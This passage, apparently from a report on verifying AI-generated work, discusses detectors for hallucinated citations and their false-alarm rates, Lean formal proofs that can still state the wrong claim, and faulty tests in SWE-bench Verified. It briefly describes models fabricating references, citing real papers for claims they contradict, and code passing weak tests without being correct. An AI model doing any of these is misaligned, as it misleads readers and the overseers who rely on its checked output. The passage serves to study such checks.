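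Even the lower figure is a problem when fabricated references are rare. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.39% of references in papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2025 were hallucinated, or 39 in every 10,000. The table shows what would happen at three false-alarm rates, assuming each checker caught nearly all of the 39.

| False-alarm rate | Real references flagged | Precision |
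|---|---|---|
| 51%, as for RefChecker | About 5,050 | Under 1% |
| 4.3%, the lowest in HALLMARK | About 430 | 8% |
| 2%, estimated from GhostCite's hand check | About 200 | 16% |

An editor could reduce the work by first checking papers with several unmatched references. *HalluCitation Matters* reports that extraction errors and overly strict matching rarely cause several mismatches in a row.

A stronger model may raise fewer false alarms but miss more fabrications. *CiteAudit* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on 3,586 real references, but missed more of the 2,500 fabricated ones than some other systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most fabrications but also flagged many real references.

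Partly correct references are harder to judge than complete inventions. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) used 100 known fabrications to test a tool that looks up references in the Semantic Scholar database. The tool labelled 66 as probable hallucinations and 28 as partial matches, and missed six. Those six combined several kinds of error, such as real details attached to a false reference. The test included no real references, so it could not measure false alarms.

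None of these checks shows that a paper supports the claim it is cited for. A model can cite a real paper for a claim the paper contradicts, and the database will still return a perfect match. To catch this, a detector has to check the claim against the paper's text, which is the same task as judging an answer against a source text.

### Formal proofs and faulty tests

A formal proof allows a much stricter check. People or language models can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language, and a small program then verifies every step. The check doesn't depend on how someone found the proof, and the program isn't a language model, so it doesn't repeat the generator's errors. A larger model may write longer and more difficult proofs, but more persuasive wording can't make an invalid step pass.

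In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include Lean proofs, which mathematicians can check by machine. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. To check those, mathematicians have to follow the argument themselves or use another model as a judge, and either can miss a subtle mistake.

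Even a valid Lean proof may prove the wrong statement. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0, so a model can prove that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers *a* and *b*. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would believe something false, since 3 − 5 is −2. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the author intended. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it again requires a judgement about meaning.

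Software tests are easier to write than formal proofs, but they are weaker evidence that a program is correct. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. If every test of a sorting program uses a list already in order, a program that returns the list unchanged will pass. Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring a particular error message the instructions never mentioned.

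In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the share is probably lower in the rest of the set. But even if all the other problems had sound tests, about 16% of the whole set would have faulty ones.

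As generators improve, faulty tests cause a larger share of their recorded failures. Suppose 82 of the 500 problems have tests that reject every solution, and the other 418 have perfect tests. A model that solves half the problems in each group will fail 291 tests, and 41 of those failures (14%) will be correct solutions. A model that solves 95% of each group will fail about 103 tests, and about 78 of those failures (76%) will be correct solutions.
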